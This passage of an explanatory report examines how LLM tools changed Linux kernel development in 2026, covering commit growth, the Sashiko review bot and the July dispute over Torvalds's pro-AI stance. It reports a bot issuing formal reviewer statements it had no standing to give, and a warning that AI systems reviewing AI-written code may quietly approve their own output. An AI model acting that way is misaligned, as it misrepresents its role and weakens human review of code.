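The age of the bugs would be more revealing. If developers were making more mistakes only because they were writing more code, most of the additional tags should point to commits from the last release or two. More of them should point to old commits, like the one behind the eight-year-old race, if LLMs were searching code that no one had read for years. Corbet's count for Linux 6.16 shows that the tags contain the data for this comparison.

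### What a convincing estimate would need

If Linux 7.3 would have had as many commits as 7.0 without LLMs, AI accounts for about 4,500 of its 18,765 commits, or 24%. This is probably the right order of magnitude, but it depends entirely on that assumption. Without AI, the project might have grown anyway as more people joined. Growth might also have been lower in some places and higher in others, since maintainers who spend time on AI-generated patches have less time to write their own.

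A count of commits made with AI help wouldn't show how much of the growth AI caused, even if every contributor disclosed that help. An experienced developer who has an LLM write a routine patch might have sent the same patch without it. AI can also cause a commit that it had no part in writing. Hyrax reports that Kroah-Hartman proposed deleting a 2,148-line driver from 1999 because LLMs had begun to find "interesting" things in it that would waste maintainers' time.

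A better estimate could start with a random sample of a few hundred commits from before and after the end of 2025. Researchers would sort them into new features, repairs and clean-ups, and find out how old each repaired bug was. They would then ask each commit's author how they found the problem and whether they would have worked on it without an LLM. The answers would be imperfect, but the commits don't contain this information.

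The researchers could also compare subsystems that adopted AI review early with those that adopted it late. If repairs rose by 40% in the early group and 15% in the late group, the difference of 25 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the effect of AI review. That estimate would be too high if the early adopters were already growing fastest, as networking may have been, and too low if outsiders were using LLMs to search for bugs in both groups, which they were.

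AI is still a plausible cause, and the only explanation considered here that fits the timing, the successive record windows, the small scattered fixes and the rush of newcomers. But the evidence supports Torvalds's impression that AI is the main cause better than it supports any particular percentage.

### Has the flood peaked?

In his announcement of 7.4-rc2 on 8 November, Torvalds passed on good news from BPF maintainer Alexei Starovoitov, who claimed that BPF fixes were now arriving faster than new bug reports. Torvalds thought most other areas hadn't reached that point. He wrote that "we _may_ be starting to see the tide starting to turn", but added, "Don't hold your breath".

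The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* turned this into more "AI-written fixes than bug reports" in BPF. Torvalds said that AI fixes had driven much of the release candidate as a whole, but not that AI had written the BPF fixes. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) points out that he identified neither the tools nor the patches.

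Starovoitov's claim is about whether BPF's developers can keep up with bug reports, so it doesn't mean that fewer are coming in. If the developers get 50 reports a week and fix 60 bugs, their backlog shrinks by ten. If they later get 80 reports a week and fix 90 bugs, the backlog still shrinks by ten, even though more reports are coming in.

They may be keeping up through unusual effort. The announcement lists 40 commits by Starovoitov himself, 12 of them tests, judging by their titles. Few subsystems have a maintainer who can do that much in one release candidate. The late work also varies in importance. The same list includes a fix for networking code that used memory after freeing it, as well as typo corrections in the comments of the 9p file system.

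The next release candidates were also large. *Linus Torvalds anuncia el lanzamiento de Linux 7.4-rc4* (González, 2026) reports that Torvalds called rc4 huge and full of small fixes everywhere. On 29 November, rc5 was again larger than a normal fifth candidate, according to *Linux Kernel 7.4 RC5 Released* (sk, 2026). Tests for the ext4 file system and the removal of an old driver accounted for much of its size, but Torvalds also noted many small fixes to rarely used error paths, where LLMs are good at finding bugs.

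Large release candidates could mean that bug reports are still increasing, or that reports have peaked and developers are producing many fixes as they clear the backlog. Weekly counts of incoming reports for each subsystem would be better evidence of a peak. Even a fall in those counts might not last, since a better model can find bugs that its predecessors missed. Sashiko's results improved a lot with Gemini 4 Carbon, and anyone who runs a similar model on old kernel code may start the next wave of reports.

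## The July 2026 dispute over using AI at all

In July 2026, developers on linux-media, the mailing list for camera, television and video drivers, went from arguing about how to deliver Sashiko's reviews to arguing about whether the kernel project should use AI at all. According to LINUX.ORG.RU, they were discussing a link between Sashiko and Patchwork, a program that collects patches from a mailing list and tracks their status.

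### From a question about email to "fork it"

Laurent Pinchart, who works on camera drivers, expected maintainers who wanted to act on Sashiko's reviews to "triage and verify them first before bothering authors", as quoted by chgxvjh, a commenter on a discussion site. He cited recommendations from the Software Freedom Conservancy in support.

Roman Gushchin replied that such a rule would prevent Sashiko from doing its job of helping maintainers. He added that the text Pinchart had cited "expresses a very anti-LLM position in general", and suggested discussing that directly. The commenter chgxvjh thought Gushchin was describing Pinchart's request and called the description absurd, but *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds To Anti-AI Devs* (Killian, 2026) reports that he meant the Conservancy's recommendations.

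Torvalds answered "Yes" to Gushchin's description and wrote that this was not the kernel's position. He said anyone who had a problem with that could "do the open-source thing and fork it", meaning start a separate version of the kernel, or "just walk away". He sent the message at 20:06 Pacific time on 14 July, so some reports date it to the 15th.

Pinchart had asked who should check a review first, and the answer depends largely on how many findings are wrong. Suppose Sashiko produces 100 findings on one list, 20 of them false. A maintainer would have to check all 100 to spare patch authors the 20 false ones, and the authors would still have to deal with the other 80. If 60 were false, the same work would spare them 60. At the error rates Sashiko's developers report, Gushchin's argument seems better for experienced authors, but Pinchart's is stronger for beginners, who may follow a wrong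 suggestion.

Torvalds didn't settle this. In the copy of his message posted in a discussion with BartyDeCanter, he wrote that LLM tools should "help maintainers instead of just causing them pain", but did not mention patch authors.

### What the Conservancy recommended

The top recommendation in Software Freedom Conservancy's *LLM-Backed Generative AI Recommendations* is that the community should "support, not just tolerate, those who outright reject" such systems. But the Conservancy also offers continuing help to projects that work with proprietary LLMs and considers how these tools might advance free software, so its position is not simply anti-LLM.

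The Conservancy also wrote that every contributor "deserves self-determination" about LLMs, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds To Critics of AI Coding On Linux*. Torvalds similarly replied that "We're not forcing anybody to use it", but said he would "very loudly ignore" people who argued against others using it.

These two positions conflict when one developer's choice affects another. If a maintainer turns on Sashiko's emails, an author who rejects LLMs gets an LLM's review anyway. Nine days after Torvalds's message, the free-software developer Drew DeVault (2026) wrote in *AI in Linux* that opponents of AI could once just refrain from writing patches with it, but that contributors now increasingly have to respond to AI-generated feedback.

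### Whose time the reviews take

Developers had been arguing about Sashiko's emails since the spring. On 16 May, Kozlowski (2026) objected in *Stop false review statements* that the bot had issued a reviewer's statement, the formal declaration behind a Reviewed-by tag. "You are a bot, a tool," he wrote. He also said it produced so many false positives and misleading comments that he refused to consider the result a review. The thread grew to 55 messages.

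Gushchin answered that subsystems had to opt in to the emails and that maintainers had chosen every setting then in use. One developer in the thread was still dissatisfied, because opting in a subsystem meant opting in its whole mailing list. He still received all the reviews through b4, a program that downloads a patch and the discussion about it. He wanted Sashiko to send reviews only to people who had asked for them.

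A few days later, developers of KVM, the part of the kernel that runs virtual machines, had a similar disagreement. Sean Christopherson "really, really" wanted the emails because Sashiko had found an almost embarrassing number of bugs. He pointed out that anyone could easily filter out the emails. Janosch Frank saw a clear separation between human and non-human feedback. A filter helps people who only read the list, but it doesn't help an author whose maintainer expects an answer to every finding.

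Some of this work is unpaid. A volunteer who explains why a finding is wrong also helps improve a service that runs on Google's model, because Sashiko's developers use such replies to revise its prompts. The prompts are public, so others benefit too, but the volunteer may not have wanted to help.

Torvalds accepted part of this objection. TechSpot's *Linus Torvalds tells AI critics to fork Linux or walk away* quotes him calling AI a "somewhat painful tool" for maintainers' workloads. He proposed improving the tools, which is reasonable for a system that can be adjusted to change who receives its output and how cautious it is. Better tools do less about people who send the kernel careless AI patches from their own accounts.

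### Proprietary models and the memory of BitKeeper

Kozlowski also called Sashiko "completely closed-source". Gushchin replied that this was untrue, since the program itself is open source and can work with open models.

Theodore Ts'o, who maintains the ext4 file system, compared Sashiko with Intel's zero-day bot, a closed-source service that tests kernel patches on Intel's expensive hardware. Kernel developers had accepted the bot because its reports were useful and had few false alarms, though some complained about it in the bar at a conference. The ext4 developers had decided to treat Sashiko the same way.

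Pinchart thought the comparison was backwards. Intel's bot was a closed program, but it ran open tools such as compilers, so if it reported that a patch didn't compile, anyone could run the same compiler and see why. Sashiko is an open program that developers can run themselves, but it relies on Google's closed Gemini model, which they can't inspect or keep using if Google retires it.

Kernel development has depended on a proprietary tool before. From 2002, developers stored the kernel's history in BitKeeper, a commercial program whose owner let them use it for free. The owner withdrew that offer in 2005, and Torvalds wrote Git to replace BitKeeper. Some Slashdot readers took this as a warning about Sashiko. Others replied that Torvalds had used the best tool available and replaced it when he had to.

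Both readings are fair, but losing Sashiko should be less disruptive than losing BitKeeper, which left the project urgently needing another way to manage its code. If Sashiko became unavailable, the project would still have its human reviewers, provided that they had kept up their skills.

### Will reviewers lose their skill?

In the spring, Jakub Kicinski had worried that AI reviews might discourage people from reviewing. In July, one Slashdot reader doubted that people would stay diligent after using LLMs for a long time. Another described a company where AI tools reviewed AI-written changes, and warned that several human approvals might then show only that one popular model had rated its own code favorably.

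Suppose human reviewers catch two thirds of the bugs in new patches and Sashiko catches half of what they miss. One bug in six gets through, compared with one in three without Sashiko. If the reviewers relax and catch only half, one in four gets through, which is still better than the original one in three. If they catch only a third, one in three gets through, and the combination is no better than the original human review. This assumes that Sashiko also catches half of the bugs the reviewers stop catching, which nobody has tested.

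If Google ended the service when reviewers were catching only half of the bugs, the other half would get through, 50% more than before Sashiko. Reviewers could therefore gradually lose skill without anyone noticing, as long as the AI compensated.

Torvalds's closest reply was that "natural intelligence" isn't always that great either. This is a good answer to the complaint that AI makes mistakes, but it doesn't address the worry that human reviewers will become worse.

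### Code of unknown origin

Copyright matters much more for AI-written patches than for AI reviews. Ellie (2026), a free-software contributor from outside the kernel project, made that distinction in May in *Concerns about AI code in the kernel*, objecting to LLM output in the kernel's code but not worrying much about LLMs pointing out bugs. In a follow-up, *Linux Firmware AI Agents and Unlicensed Snippets*, Ellie doubted that developers were using LLMs only for routine work such as copying fixes to older kernels, and suggested that some of the supposedly new code might come from an unknown source, with a few adjustments.

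Ts'o had made a similar distinction in April. He thought the project could safely ignore copyright when an LLM reviewed code, but not when developers pasted LLM-generated text into the documentation. A review that only identifies a missing check adds no generated text to the kernel, so the objection would apply to Sashiko only if an author copied code it had suggested.

Torvalds's July message didn't mention copyright, which the project leaves to the person who signs off on a patch.

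### Energy, prices and influence

DeVault asked how much carbon dioxide and fresh water a better code review is worth. He wrote that AI data centres burn fossil fuels, or use clean electricity that could have replaced fossil fuels elsewhere, while heatwaves in India exceed 50°C. He also argued that AI companies drive up the price of computer hardware, and that a better patch is of little use to someone who can no longer afford a computer to run Linux on.

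The emissions from Sashiko's own reviews are probably small. The reviews cost an estimated $240,000 to $1.6 million a year. If a tenth of that pays for electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and generating each kilowatt-hour emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide, the reviews cause about 100 to 640 tonnes of emissions a year, or about as much as 20 to 140 people at the world average. The one-tenth share is a guess, and the estimate leaves out training the models and manufacturing the hardware.

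DeVault's argument about influence doesn't depend on these numbers. He expects AI companies to cite Torvalds's support to boards and governments, which would give the kernel's endorsement a much larger effect than the kernel's own electricity use. That seems plausible, but it's hard to know how much one more endorsement matters to such large companies.

Torvalds did not address energy or influence. In the passage Willison (2026) reproduced, he mentions "other questions around AI", such as its economics, only to separate them from whether it is useful.

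### "Technical merit" as a reason

Torvalds argued that the kernel community makes decisions "primarily based on technical merit", and that the social side is a benefit of open source but not its purpose. Pinchart persisted, and according to a reader's comment on Slashdot, Torvalds wrote, "If you don't have technical reasons, you don't have reasons", and told him to keep his ethics in his personal life.

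DeVault called this hypocritical. Torvalds chose version 2 of the GPL, which obliges companies that distribute a modified kernel to share their source code, and he rejected version 3 partly on moral grounds. DeVault conceded that version 2 also produces a better kernel because companies contribute their drivers. Torvalds could therefore defend that choice on technical merit alone, but his objection to version 3 is harder to explain that way.

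Torvalds does seem to apply a narrower test fairly consistently, which is whether a choice helps the kernel. That can be a reasonable way to run a software project, but it leaves out any harm to people outside the project, however large, so it can't show that DeVault is wrong about energy or prices.

In a message reproduced in chgxvjh's discussion, Giacomo Tesio, who took part in the thread, wrote that Torvalds "faithfully serves the interests of his employers" and pointed out that the Linux Foundation's members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. The Foundation pays Torvalds, so he does have a conflict of interest. But big technology companies were also funding the Foundation in 2024, when he called the AI industry 90 percent marketing. He has since used AI on his own code, which explains his change of mind at least as well as the Foundation's funding does.

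### Could objectors fork the kernel?

Anyone may legally copy the kernel and develop it separately, but DeVault considers this impossible in practice because no new group could match the knowledge and money behind the original or keep up with its changes. He adds that the kernel's developers deliberately make separate versions hard to maintain, for instance by changing internal interfaces without notice.

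Developers of a fork without AI-written code would also have to screen nearly 300 commits a day from Torvalds's version for AI help, which many contributors never disclosed. They could avoid this by no longer taking changes from his version, but the fork would then lose the security fixes too.

They would also have to define AI carefully. In LWN's *Quote of the week*, Ts'o pointed out that the maintainers of long-term kernels were using neural networks as early as 2018 to find fixes worth copying into them. A strict ban on everything built with such help would mean going back to the kernel in Debian 8, which came out in 2015, and few opponents of LLMs want that.

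### Projects that restrict AI-written code

NetBSD, a free operating system, adopted a much stricter policy in May 2024. Under its developer guidelines, LLM-generated code is presumed to be "tainted", and nobody may add any without written permission from the project's core team. NetBSD's permissive licence lets companies build closed products from its code. If an LLM reproduced GPL code there, those companies could unknowingly take on obligations that the licence is meant to spare them. Linux is already under the GPL, so copied GPL code would be less of a problem there, though it can't accept code copied from a proprietary program either.

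In June 2025 the project behind QEMU, a program that emulates computers and often works with KVM, decided to decline contributions that contain AI-generated content, because it wasn't clear how anyone could certify their copyright status. The kernel's developers faced the same legal uncertainty and decided that a human signature was enough. The licence doesn't explain QEMU's decision, because most of QEMU is under version 2 of the GPL, like the kernel, and its contributors sign the same Developer Certificate of Origin.

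Project size probably explains some of the difference. About 200 people contribute to a typical QEMU release, compared with 3,021 for Linux 7.3. A small project has fewer reviewers to spare for bad patches, and its reviewers can more easily get to know the contributors. If Dave Airlie is right that about 90% of kernel contributors use LLMs, either the kernel would lose a large share of its patches under a ban or many contributors would ignore the ban.

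EFF, a digital-rights organisation with several small software projects, chose a middle course for similar reasons. It finds LLM-generated code "exhausting to review", especially for small teams, but it didn't ban LLMs outright because so many people use them that it couldn't enforce a ban.

QEMU's policy allowed developers to use AI to debug and analyse code, as long as none of the output went into a patch. A project could therefore refuse all AI-written code and still use a tool like Sashiko. According to a Slashdot reader, Ts'o said in the July thread that it was unhelpful to lump all uses of LLMs together.

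### What happened afterwards

Maintainers can still decline AI reviews, because the review emails remain optional for each subsystem. They may also reject AI-made patches, as Greg Kroah-Hartman does in drivers/staging.

Patch authors have less choice. No kernel-wide rule requires them to answer Sashiko's comments, but if a subsystem's maintainer relies on those comments, an author who ignores them may not get the patch accepted. Pinchart wanted a rule that someone should check the comments first, but it applies only where maintainers choose to follow it.

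No fork or prominent resignation seems to have followed. Pinchart stayed, and in October he argued with Torvalds again, this time about disclosure. The number of contributors grew in Linux 7.3, the first version whose merge window opened after the dispute, but there were so many newcomers that it could easily have grown even if a few dozen people had quietly stopped sending patches.
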